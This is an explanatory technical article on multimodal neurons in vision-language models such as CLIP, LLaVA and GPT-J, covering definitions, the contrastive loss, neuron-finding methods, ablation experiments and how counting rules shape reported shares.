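# Multimodal neurons in vision-language models: how they are counted, where they sit and how they change during training

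## Neurons, vision-language models and contrastive training

A multimodal neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to the same concept whether it appears in a picture or in words. Such units occur in vision-language models, which take in both images and text to match photographs with captions, search pictures by description or answer questions about an image. The term entered the field in 2021, when a group led from OpenAI described such units in CLIP, a model the company had announced two months earlier. Researchers have since counted multimodal neurons in CLIP and related models, located them at various depths and followed them through training. The counts differ a good deal, partly because researchers do not all count the same thing.

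### Neurons, layers and depth

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list, called the layer's activation vector. A neuron is one coordinate of this vector, and its value, called its activation, changes from input to input. A neuron "fires" when its activation is above a threshold that the researcher chooses. A layer's depth is its position in the series.

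Most of the models that matter here are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or square patches of an image, and carries one vector per token through all its layers. Each layer adds two things to a token's vector: an attention term, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small two-layer network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. In a transformer, "neuron" usually means a unit in the middle of the MLP. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, write the MLP's contribution as

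$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{in}}\,h)$$

where $h$ is the token's vector and GELU is a smooth nonlinear function. The activation of neuron $k$ is entry $k$ of $\mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{in}}h)$. The neuron's whole effect is to add one fixed vector, its own part of $W_{\text{out}}$, to the token's vector in proportion to that activation. So there are always two facts to learn about an MLP neuron: which inputs make it fire, and what it adds when it does.

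The language model inside LLaVA, a widely studied open vision-language model, has 32 layers with 11,008 MLP neurons each, or 352,256 in all, according to *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025). The coordinates of a model's output vector also count as neurons, and much of the research on CLIP covers only these. There are far fewer of them. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) gives 512 for the small CLIP model ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers, and 768 for the larger ViT-L/14, which has 24.

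### Three architectures

A dual encoder has one network for images and another for text, and the two share no weights. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its image encoder is either a ResNet (a convolutional network) or a Vision Transformer, and its text encoder is a transformer. A final linear map in each encoder gives the two representations the same number of dimensions, and each vector is then rescaled to length one. The resulting vectors, called embeddings, lie on the same sphere for images and texts, and the dot product of two embeddings measures their similarity. To classify a photograph, a user embeds the names of the candidate classes and picks the name whose embedding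 is closest to the photograph's. CLIP still matters in 2026 largely as a component of other systems. Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, list its uses in image generators and as the vision part of larger models.

In a single-tower model the same weights process both modalities. *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate linear layer for each modality to turn image patches and word pieces into vectors of equal width. One transformer then processes all of them, with no explicit signal of which modality a token came from. *CLIPPO* (Tschannen, Mustafa and Houlsby, 2022) removes even the separate input layers by drawing each caption as an image, so the network receives only pixels. It has far fewer weights than the paper's two-network baseline but is somewhat less accurate. On the ImageNet classification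 test, with no training on its labels, the baseline scored 65.1 percent with 203 million parameters and CLIPPO scored 61.4 percent with 93 million. Some single-tower models learn without comparing images with captions. *NeoMME* (Lac and Wu, 2026) passes patches and words through one encoder together and trains it to restore masked text. Parts of a single-tower model can still specialize in one modality. LIMoE's transformer distributes tokens among alternative subnetworks, or "experts", and some of these came to specialize in a single modality without being assigned to it.

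A decoder-based model is a language model with a vision encoder attached. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), takes image features from a CLIP ViT-L/14 and multiplies them by a trainable matrix, the projector, to match the dimensions of the language model's word vectors. The language model then receives them as visual tokens alongside the text tokens. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats this combination of a strong frozen vision encoder, a shallow projector and a conversational language model as the minimal template for decoder-based models. Developers first train the projector alone on image-caption pairs, then tune it together with part of the language model on questions and answers about images. The training objective is to predict the next word. CLIP's own objective is used only earlier, to train the vision encoder.

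### The contrastive loss and its temperature

CLIP and the contrastive single-tower models learn from a batch of $N$ matching image-text pairs at a time. Training raises the similarity of each image to its own caption relative to its similarity to the other $N-1$ captions, and does the same for each caption across the images. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $y_j$ that of caption $j$, both of length one. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the two halves of the loss as

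$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)},\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{T\to I} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_j\cdot y_i/\tau)}$$

and the contrastive loss is their average. Each fraction is a probability: it converts the similarities of one image to all $N$ captions (or of one caption to all $N$ images) into positive numbers that sum to one, and picks out the number for the true match. The loss falls to zero as that probability approaches one. The temperature $\tau$ scales the similarities first. Many papers give its inverse, the logit scale, so a temperature of 0.01 is a logit scale of 100.

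A batch of two pairs shows how this works. One pair is a photograph of a dog with the caption "a dog", and the other is a photograph of a car with the caption "a parked car". With invented numbers, the dog photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the car caption, and the car photograph has a similarity of 0.25 with its own caption and 0.15 with the dog caption. With two candidates, each term of the loss reduces to $\log(1+e^{-d/\tau})$, where $d$ is the similarity of the right match minus that of the wrong one.

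| Comparison | Margin $d$ | Loss at $\tau=1$ | Loss at $\tau=0.07$ | Loss at $\tau=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph, two captions | 0.10 | 0.644 | 0.215 | 0.00005 |
| Car photograph, two captions | 0.10 | 0.644 | 0.215 | 0.00005 |
| Dog caption, two photographs | 0.15 | 0.621 | 0.111 | 0.0000003 |
| Car caption, two photographs | 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.398 | 0.0067 |
| Average | | 0.645 | 0.235 | 0.0017 |

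Guessing at random between two candidates gives a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693. At a temperature of 1, the batch's loss is barely lower than this, even though every correct match already has the highest similarity. At 0.01 the loss is almost zero, and about 99 percent of the remainder comes from the car caption, which has the smallest margin. A low temperature makes training concentrate on cases where a wrong match is nearly as similar as the correct one. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) describes the resulting probabilities as winner-takes-all.

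CLIP's temperature is a learned parameter. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and capped the logit scale at 100 because training became unstable beyond that point. By the end of training, the temperature had settled at 0.01. Each batch held 32,768 image-caption pairs, so a training step involved more than a billion image-caption combinations, of which 32,768 were true matches.

The losses in the table depend only on margins, so subtracting 0.1 from all four similarities leaves every loss unchanged. A model can therefore reach a low loss while its images and captions lie far apart on the sphere, as CLIP does. This separation of image and text embeddings into different regions of the shared output space is called the modality gap. Liang and colleagues measured it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, and found 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 captioned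 photographs, on a sphere of radius one. Its causes are still in dispute. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists explanations ranging from random initialization to flawed training data. Because of the gap, some output coordinates have a different average value on images than on captions, which makes it harder to compare how a single neuron responds to the two.

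### Three things called a multimodal neuron

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, used the term "multimodal neurons" for units in CLIP's image encoder. They took it from neuroscience, where a 2005 letter in *Nature* had described cells in the human brain that responded to one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and an image of the written name. CLIP's best-known counterpart is a "Spider-Man" neuron, which according to OpenAI responds to a picture of a spider, a picture of the word "spider" and the comic-book character. All of these inputs are images, including the word, so CLIP's text encoder is not involved. Goh and colleagues state this explicitly. They treat agreement with the text encoder as a further form of multimodality, which they consider less interesting because the training objective leads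 one to expect it. A unit needs only an image encoder to respond to both a thing and its written name, so such units can occur in a dual encoder, a single-tower model or LLaVA's vision encoder.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) work at CLIP's output instead and treat each coordinate of the shared space as a neuron. In the dot product $x\cdot y=\sum_k x_k y_k$, coordinate $k$ of an image embedding multiplies only coordinate $k$ of a text embedding. Training therefore ties the two together, and one can regard them as a single unit with an image side and a text side. Such a unit is multimodal if it is active for both an image and its caption. This definition requires image and text embeddings in one space, which dual encoders and contrastive single-tower models have but LLaVA's language model does not. In a dual encoder, the method also works only at the output. A neuron halfway up the image encoder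 has no counterpart in the text encoder, because training does not match the numbering of neurons between the two encoders.

In single-tower and decoder-based models, the same neuron can process both image tokens and text tokens. This is impossible in a dual encoder, where no neuron receives both inputs. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* records the activation of each neuron in LLaVA's language model on both kinds of token and classifies a neuron as multimodal if it fires on both. Schwettmann and colleagues also study a shared network. They use GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, and feed it image features through a single linear layer from an image encoder trained without language. But they call a neuron multimodal if it fires on image content and pushes the next predicted word toward a matching term. For example, one neuron in layer 14 fires on pictures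 of horses and raises the probability of words like "horses" and "ponies". Their definition does not require the neuron to fire on the word "horse" in a prompt.

Authors do not always keep these usages apart. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) describes the CLIP units of 2021 as firing for a concept "whether it appears as an image or as text" and the GPT-J units as similar. That holds only if "text" can mean a picture of a word for CLIP and a predicted word for GPT-J. CLIPPO is the exception where the usages coincide, because its captions are pictures and one network processes everything. An output coordinate that is active for a photograph and its caption is therefore also a unit of an image encoder that responds to a thing and its written description, and a unit of a shared network.

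### Share, activation balance and the counting rule

The share of multimodal neurons is the fraction that a stated rule classifies as multimodal. Some studies instead compute the share over features, which are units that a second network extracts from the activations. Activation balance is how a single neuron's response divides between images and text, on a scale from image only to text only.

Changing the classification rule can change the share of neurons counted as multimodal, even if the network stays the same. Suppose an output coordinate averages 0.3 on a set of photographs and 0.1 on their captions, so three quarters of its response comes from images. It is multimodal if the rule requires only some response to both, but it is an image neuron if the rule says a multimodal neuron can get at most two thirds of its response from either one. Output coordinates can also be negative, so researchers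 have to decide whether a strongly negative value counts as a response.

The choice of test data matters as much. A neuron that fires on photographs of cats and on the word "invoice" responds to both modalities, but it is not multimodal in the strict sense, which requires the same concept in both. Distinguishing it from a true cat neuron requires images and texts with matched content; average activations over unrelated images and sentences are not enough. In shared networks, the number of tokens also differs between modalities. An image enters GPT-J as 196 tokens in the experiments of Schwettmann and colleagues, whereas a caption may have only a dozen. If a single active token suffices, a neuron has far more chances to qualify on the image side. Some neurons may also never respond to the test data. If half of all neurons are silent, leaving them out of the total doubles the multimodal share.

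## Finding multimodal neurons by inspection and by switching them off

The researchers who first described multimodal neurons examined units one at a time to work out what made each of them fire, and did not calculate what share of units were multimodal. Later researchers studied decoder-based models, where one can also trace a unit's effect on the next word. They checked their findings by switching units off and reading the resulting captions.

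### Inspecting units in CLIP's image encoder

Goh and colleagues mainly studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model. The encoder is a ResNet, and this layer has about 2,560 neurons. They gathered three kinds of evidence about a neuron. The first was feature visualization, which produces an artificial image by having an optimizer change the input step by step to make the neuron fire more. The second was dataset examples, the real images in a large collection that activate the neuron most. For the third, they drew English words as pictures and noted which words gave the highest activation.

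Feature visualization works badly on a neuron with several distinct triggers, because the optimizer either blends them into nonsense or settles on one. The group therefore steered it toward a theme, such as faces or written text. They collected images of the theme, trained a linear classifier on the network's lower layers to tell those images from ordinary ones, and maximized

$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

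Here $x$ is the image, $g$ computes the lower-layer activations, $f$ computes the neuron's activation from those, $w$ contains the classifier's weights and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gradient $\nabla f$ filters out lower-layer activity that does not affect the neuron. Running the procedure once per theme gives a separate picture of each thing the neuron responds to.

The Spider-Man unit is neuron 244 of this layer, and two members of the group noticed it among the dataset examples. It fires for spiders, the written word "spider", the comic-book character and spider-themed icons. For contrast, the group showed a person-detecting neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier, which responds to photographed faces but not noticeably to drawn faces or to text. The comparison with the brain is based on recordings from the medial temporal lobe. One cell there fired for Halle Berry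 dressed as Catwoman but not for other famous actors, according to Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation*.

To learn how typical such clear cases are, Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the layer and judged them by eye, using the kinds of evidence just described. They found 76 percent interpretable, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 64 to 88 percent. Another 18 percent were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated but individually understandable things. The researchers could not interpret the remaining three neurons (6 percent). The 76 percent is the share of neurons judged interpretable, which need not be multimodal. The same layer has neurons for art styles, for counting and for the letters "-ing", which a person can name even if they don't respond to both a thing and its written name.

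The group came closer to a real count with what they call region neurons, which respond to a part of the world through its place names, landmarks, clothing or outline on a map. For 64 neurons, 2.5 percent of the layer, the five words that activated the neuron most were all geographic. That rule misses a Canada neuron that responds most strongly to the word "hockey", so the group also estimated the share in the same network by looser criteria, at about 4 percent with a conservative definition and as much as 8 percent with a liberal one.

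Top-activating images also show only the extreme end of a neuron's range. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, the group collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees, and a person who did not know the activations sorted them into categories. More than 90 percent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations had to do with Trump. Photographs of close associates such as Mike Pence produced weaker responses. Plotting the categories against activation shows the neuron's precision, the proportion of strongly activating images that show the concept, but not its recall, because images of the concept that barely activate the neuron are lost among the countless other images near zero.

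Inspection alone does not show that the network uses a neuron for anything. Goh and colleagues made one direct check, on neurons that their analysis had linked to words for emotions. They fed the image encoder a blank image, raised the activation of the neuron most closely tied to an emotion word, and confirmed that the image's match with that word in the text encoder increased. They also pasted words onto photographs, which they call a typographic attack. In 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the word "trash" changed the label given by a classifier built on CLIP to "waste container" in 95.4 percent of cases while altering under 8 percent of the pixels. "Shark" succeeded in 62.2 percent of cases, "meow" (for a Siamese cat) in 46.5 percent and a string of dollar signs (for a piggy bank) in 36.4 percent. The group had found some of these words by inspecting neurons. For example, the neuron for piggy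 banks also fires on "price" and "cheap". They could therefore use their interpretations of neurons to predict a failure of the whole system, which is good evidence that those interpretations were right. But a pasted word changes the activation of many neurons at once, so the attack cannot show that any single neuron was responsible.

Inspection can also miss a concept altogether. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspect that the network stores this knowledge as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated form. Most famous people also have no neuron of their own.

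### Tracing a word back to neurons in a text-only model

Schwettmann and colleagues started instead from a language model that writes captions, so they could pick a word in a caption and look for the neurons that produced it. They connected the image encoder BEIT to GPT-J through a linear layer, the only part trained to match images with text, using an image-captioning dataset. They gave the model the image tokens followed by "A picture of", and it continued with its most probable tokens. The target $c$ was the first noun in the resulting caption.

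The method gives each neuron $k$ a score at each image patch $p$:

$$g_{k,c} = Z^k_p\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z^k_p}$$

$Z^k_p$ is the neuron's value at that patch, taken just before the nonlinear function, and $y_c$ is the logit of the noun, the raw number that the model later converts into a probability. The derivative measures how much the logit would change if the neuron's value changed slightly. Multiplied by the value itself, it estimates how much the logit would fall if the neuron's value were zero. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the logit changes linearly with the neuron's value, but a single backward pass gives the score for every neuron. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16,384 MLP neurons, 458,752 in all, and Schwettmann and colleagues kept the 100 with the highest scores for each image.

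Next they decoded each of these neurons' outputs into tokens. A transformer's layers all add to one running sum per token, called the residual stream, and a final fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns that sum into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector, so multiplying that vector by the unembedding shows which tokens' logits it raises most. They counted a neuron as interpretable if at least seven of its top ten tokens were English words of three letters or more. Half of the high-scoring neurons passed. The others could be influential without representing a concept one could name. For example, one neuron in layer 9, whose top tokens include "lihood" and "Advertisements", ranks among the top 20 for five of the seven sample photographs for which the supplement lists neurons.

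Three checks support the interpretation of the remaining neurons. First, the decoded words matched their own images better than randomly paired ones. They scored 23.4 on CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a text matches a picture, compared with 21.7 for random pairings and 23.6 for GPT-J's full captions. Second, for 12 kinds of object, the image patches where the neurons fired most matched the object's outline better than those of random neurons from the same layers. Third, for ten ImageNet categories, neurons selected on one set of images were also most active on new images of their own category. This last check matters most because the new images played no part in the selection.

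Then came ablation, which means setting a neuron to zero and running the model again. When Schwettmann and colleagues removed the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons for an image, about 1.4 percent of the total, the probability of the noun fell by 80 percent on average. Removing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers left it almost unchanged. The captions drifted as the number grew:

| Neurons removed | First photograph | Second photograph |
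|---|---|---|
| None | a dog with a cat | a man surfing on a wave |
| Top 50 | a dog and a cat | a man in a kayak on a lake |
| Top 100 | a lion and a zebra | a man in a kayak on a lake |
| Top 800 | a tiger and a tiger | a man in a kayak |
| Top 6,400 | a tiger | a girl in the water |
| Random 6,400 | a dog with a cat | a man surfing on a wave |

As more neurons are switched off, the caption loses the specific concept first and keeps the general one much longer. In one example, the caption mentions a lion instead of a dog with 100 neurons off, mentions the dog again at 200, and no longer mentions it from 400 onward, but still includes an animal at 6,400. Not all photographs show this pattern as clearly. The caption "a cake with a message written on it" survived the removal of 400 neurons, but at 6,400 the model wrote only "the day".

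GPT-J was trained only on text, and its weights stayed frozen throughout the study, so each neuron promoted the same words before an image encoder was attached. One neuron, for example, already pushed the model toward "horses" and "ponies", and the linear layer only had to produce vectors that activated it. The study therefore shows that a network can have multimodal neurons without being trained jointly on images and text.

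Schwettmann and colleagues tested whether the linear layer simply translates the picture into words, which GPT-J then reads like any other text. They found the five vocabulary tokens nearest to each image vector. These tokens fitted the picture no better than tokens found in the same way for random vectors (CLIPScores of 19.17 and 19.22), and they concluded that the translation takes place inside the language model. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the test detects only image vectors that lie close to the vector of an actual word. A layer trained on captions could have learned to produce vectors that GPT-J treats as horse-like but that are not close to the vector for "horse", so some of the translation might happen in the linear layer undetected. The conclusion about GPT-J's neurons holds either way, since training the linear layer cannot change what those neurons write.

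### Contribution scores in LLaVA and InstructBLIP

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, dispensed with the gradient. They applied their method to LLaVA and to InstructBLIP, another decoder-based model, and used 1,000 photographs sampled from a large collection of captioned Flickr images. Their argument starts from the residual stream. Since the final vector is a sum of what every layer has added, the logit of a token $t$ is a sum too, and each MLP neuron has its own term in it:

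$$s^l_{i,t} = o^l_i\,\big(\mathbf{w}^l_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_t\big)$$

Here $o^l_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ at the last token, from which the model predicts the next word. The neuron adds the vector $\mathbf{w}^l_i$, scaled by this activation, to the stream, and $\mathbf{v}_t$ is the unembedding column for token $t$. A neuron with an activation of 3 whose vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the column for "church" contributes 1.5 to the logit of "church". Pan and colleagues computed this contribution for every noun in the captions, ranked all neurons in the model by it and took the top ones.

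For a photograph of a snow-covered church, the three highest-ranked neurons in LLaVA decode to "church", to "religious" and to a mixture of "Church", "Luther" and "Bishop". For the same picture, the gradient method of Schwettmann and colleagues returned neurons that decode to fragments such as "dex" and "pill". Over the 1,000 images, the similarity between a neuron's decoded tokens and the noun, measured by BERTScore (a comparison of texts by their embeddings), was 0.794 for the contribution score and 0.652 for the gradient score in LLaVA, and 0.726 against 0.339 in InstructBLIP. This comparison is less impressive than it appears, because the factor $\mathbf{w}^l_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_t$ in the contribution score is large when the neuron's vector points toward the noun's token. The ranking therefore favours neurons that decode to the noun, whatever part they play in recognising it in the image.

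Other results depend less on the formula. Pan and colleagues took five photographs with the same noun in their captions and compared the top 100 neurons for each. In LLaVA, more than 20 percent of these neurons were common to all five photographs, and in InstructBLIP usually more than 40 percent. With the gradient method, the overlap was mostly below 10 percent in LLaVA and below 30 percent in InstructBLIP. Shuffling the image patches changed the list of top neurons little. The selected neurons in LLaVA also fired on the image patches that showed the object, although the score uses only the last token.

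They plotted how many distinct neurons from each layer appeared in the top lists for the 1,000 images, and the neurons clustered in the higher layers of both models. Schwettmann and colleagues had found most of theirs in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28. The models differ, but the different scoring formulas would be enough to produce different results. The gradient in Schwettmann and colleagues' score includes every route by which a neuron affects the word, including routes through later layers, so an early neuron that fires on an image patch can score highly. The contribution score counts only what a neuron adds directly to the logit at the last token, so it leaves out any effect the neuron has through later layers.

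To test for a causal role, Pan and colleagues added random noise to the output vectors of the top five neurons for a noun. For a photograph that LLaVA had captioned as a tree with branches and leaves against a blue sky, noise in the "sky" neurons gave a fluent caption without a sky, while noise in the "branches" neurons gave gibberish. The same noise in five random neurons changed nothing. They then replaced the noise by a calculated edit, choosing a new output vector $\mathbf{w}'=\mathbf{w}+\Delta\mathbf{w}$ that minimizes

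$$o^l_i\,(\mathbf{w}'\cdot\mathbf{v}_0-\mathbf{w}'\cdot\mathbf{v}_1)+\beta\,\lVert\Delta\mathbf{w}\rVert_2$$

where $\mathbf{v}_0$ belongs to the old word, $\mathbf{v}_1$ to the new one, and $\beta$ limits the size of the change. After an edit from "bird" to "cat", made on one photograph, LLaVA described a bird in a second photograph as a cat and gave an unaltered caption for a waterfall. This is more convincing than the noise, since the intervention had the predicted effect on a new image and spared an unrelated one. *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* later carried this line of work on with an attribution method for the knowledge that neurons hold about each modality.

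### Removing the object from the picture

Both of these scores rank neurons by their effect on a word, and a neuron may affect the word "bear" without having much to do with bears. Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, dealt with this by changing the picture. They used MiniGPT-4, a decoder-based model, and photographs in which they could paint over the object in question so that only the background remained. In the first stage, a neuron $i$ in layer $l$ becomes a candidate if its activation $O$ is sufficiently higher on the original than on the painted-over copy, at one image patch $p$ or more:

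$$O_{\text{original}}[l,p,i]-O_{\text{painted}}[l,p,i] > \theta_a$$

The second stage keeps the candidates whose gradient score for the object's name, $O\,\partial y_c/\partial O$, exceeds another threshold $\theta_g$ at such a patch. Schwettmann and colleagues used the same score, except that they read the neuron's value at a different point. The comparison with a picture that lacks the object is new.

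The test covered 30 kinds of object, with three photographs each. For each of the three methods, Sato and Takagi selected the same number of neurons, added random noise to them at the image positions, and had the model write captions. Suppression is the proportion of captions that no longer mention the target object. Retention is the proportion of captions for pictures of other objects that still mention those objects. Both figures are averages over all objects and noise levels.

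| Method | Layers where the neurons concentrate | Suppression | Retention | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | earlier | 0.746 | 0.374 | 0.560 |
| Pan and colleagues | last | 0.372 | 0.735 | 0.554 |
| Sato and Takagi | middle to later | 0.771 | 0.696 | 0.734 |

The two-stage filter has the best balance, but the suppression column can mislead, because it counts any caption that omits the object as a success, even an incoherent one. With noise added to the neurons from the gradient method, the caption for a bear became a long run of the letter R, and at that noise level fewer than 1 percent of the captions for other objects still named them. With noise added to the neurons from the two-stage filter, the model described "a large, dark-haired man" on the same rocks. The noise was also very large, with a standard deviation of at least 40, whereas the thresholds that Sato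 and Takagi list required a rise in activation of only 0.8 to 2.5 for a neuron to become a candidate.

The design of this test makes low suppression likely for the method of Pan and colleagues, whether or not its neurons encode the object. Most of those neurons are in the last layer, so no later layer can carry what they add at an image position to the position where the next word forms.

### What an ablation can prove

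A large effect from switching neurons off shows that the model depends on them, but not what they represent. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025) ranked the units of LLaVA-1.5 by the size of their activation, averaged over photographs of ten kinds of object, without looking for concepts. They then masked the units one after another. Masking five units in the language model's MLPs was enough to destroy its output for every kind of object. On photographs of dogs, perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less predictable to the model, went from 2.2 to about 8,800, and the model produced only the end-of-text marker. The same collapse in InstructBLIP took between 1,200 and 10,600 masked units, depending on the object.

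Someone who came upon those five units while studying dogs would find that removing them abolished the word "dog" from every caption, while removing five random units did nothing. By the standard of "large effect, no effect from random neurons", they would pass as dog neurons. The random control tests whether any damage of that size would ruin the caption, but not whether the model needs these particular units for every caption. Testing that requires looking at captions of other things, as Sato and Takagi did with their retention score and Pan and colleagues did with the waterfall. Schwettmann and colleagues did not run this control in their ablations, although their check on ImageNet categories addresses the same concern. The captions in their examples also mostly remained fluent while the content changed, which would not happen if the model had lost something essential to all its output.

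Ablation can also miss a true multimodal neuron, because removing it may change nothing if another neuron does the same job.

### Why a list of top neurons is not a count

Ranking neurons by how much they contribute to the word "horse" will produce a top 100 in any network, even one with no multimodal neurons. The researcher chooses the length of the list. Schwettmann and colleagues took 100 neurons per image, and Pan and colleagues drew their histogram for several lengths. Sato and Takagi used thresholds instead, but they set these by hand for each object, with $\theta_g$ ranging from zero for an airplane to 0.002 for a snowboard.

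Pooling the lists over many images does not help. Schwettmann and colleagues used a validation set of 5,000 photographs, and 100 places for each makes 500,000 places, more than GPT-J has neurons. The number of different neurons that fill them depends on the variety of the photographs as well as on the network. The methods also consider only words that occur in the captions, so a neuron for violins cannot appear if no caption mentions violins, and its absence from the list does not show that the network lacks such a neuron.

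The lists also lack the data needed to calculate an activation balance. All three methods record a neuron's activity only while the model processes a picture. They link the neuron to language through the word it promotes and don't measure its activity on text.

The lists also disagree about depth. In MiniGPT-4, three scoring rules placed the important neurons in the earlier layers, in the middle-to-later layers and in the last layer. A histogram of selected neurons therefore depends partly on the scoring rule, and only a census that applies one rule to every neuron in every layer could show how multimodal neurons are distributed. Of the studies that examine units one by one, only Goh and colleagues' has a proper denominator, because they drew their 50 neurons from a layer of known size. However, they assessed whether a person could make sense of those neurons, not whether the neurons were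 multimodal.

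## Counting neurons in CLIP's output by their response to images and text

Multimodal neurons are easiest to count in CLIP's output, which has at most about a thousand coordinates. Each has a value for images and a value for text, and a single rule can classify every coordinate. The best-known rule is the Modality Dominance Score. It first appeared in a 2024 NeurIPS workshop abstract with the same title as the later preprint, *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which describes it at length. The published version, *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026), uses a different formula from the first preprint.

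### From activations to three classes

The published score for output coordinate $d$ is

$$R(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}|}{|z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}|+|z^{(d)}_{\text{txt},i}|}$$

where $z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}$ is the coordinate's value on image $i$ and $z^{(d)}_{\text{txt},i}$ its value on that image's caption. Yan and colleagues used about 15,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with cleaned-up captions. For each pair, the fraction is the image's share of the coordinate's total response. The score is the average of these shares. It runs from 0, for a coordinate active only on text, to 1, for a coordinate active only on images.

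Here is the calculation for one coordinate and four pairs, with invented values:

| Pair | Value on image | Value on caption | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −0.030 | 0.010 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.020 | −0.020 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Average | | | 0.55 |

The score of 0.55 is close to even, but images supply 67 percent of the coordinate's total activity over the four pairs. The difference comes from the fourth pair, which counts as much as the first even though the coordinate is almost inactive on it. If a coordinate responds strongly only to something specific, such as horses, its activity is low on nearly all of the 15,000 pairs, so its score mostly reflects how that low activity divides between images and captions.

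In the second step, Yan and colleagues classify the coordinates using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all their scores. A coordinate is text-dominant if its score is below $\mu-\sigma$, image-dominant if it is above $\mu+\sigma$, and cross-modal if it lies between the two. Suppose a model has ten output coordinates, with scores of 0.30, 0.46, 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.54, 0.55 and 0.65. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation 0.083, so the cutoffs are 0.417 and 0.583. The first coordinate is text-dominant, the last is image-dominant and the other eight (80 percent) are cross-modal.

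### Signed values and magnitudes

The first version of the preprint, from February 2025, used signed activations, which makes the ratio unreliable. If a coordinate is 0.5 on an image and −0.4 on its caption, the image's "share" is 0.5/(0.5 − 0.4), which is 5. If the values are swapped, it is −4. Such pairs are common because CLIP's output coordinates take both signs, and the share becomes larger in magnitude as the two values come closer to cancelling. Suppose 9,999 pairs each have a share of 0.5, and one more pair has an image value of 0.2001 and a caption value of −0.2. That pair's share is 2,001, which raises the average over all 10,000 pairs from 0.5 to 0.7. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because it also contains closer cancellations.

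In a May 2025 revision, Yan and colleagues replaced the signed values with magnitudes to avoid this cancellation, and the published paper keeps the change. CLIP's coordinates had leaned toward text in the first version, but leaned toward images once the paper used magnitudes. The earlier finding deserves little weight because a few near-cancellations could have produced it.

Using magnitudes keeps every share between 0 and 1 but discards the signs. The pair with 0.5 and −0.4 now has a share of 0.56, close to perfect balance, but this coordinate contributes 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2 to CLIP's dot product, which lowers the similarity of the matching pair. A coordinate that is positive on every image and negative on every caption helps to create the modality gap but could still score 0.5. Yan and colleagues present their score as a finer-grained version of Liang and colleagues' measure of this gap,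 but it doesn't detect the gap in coordinates that separate the modalities by sign.

### How far the cutoff decides the share

Because the cutoffs are calculated from a model's scores, the classes describe a coordinate's position relative to the others in that model. If every score in the ten-coordinate example rises by 0.2, the cutoffs rise by the same amount and the share of cross-modal coordinates is still 80 percent. But the cross-modal coordinates now score from 0.66 to 0.75, so images supply about two thirds to three quarters of their response. The one "text-dominant" coordinate, with a score of 0.50, is the only balanced one in the model. Moving all the scores proportionally closer to their mean would not change the share either. The share depends only on the shape of the distribution, so it cannot show whether a model's neurons are balanced.

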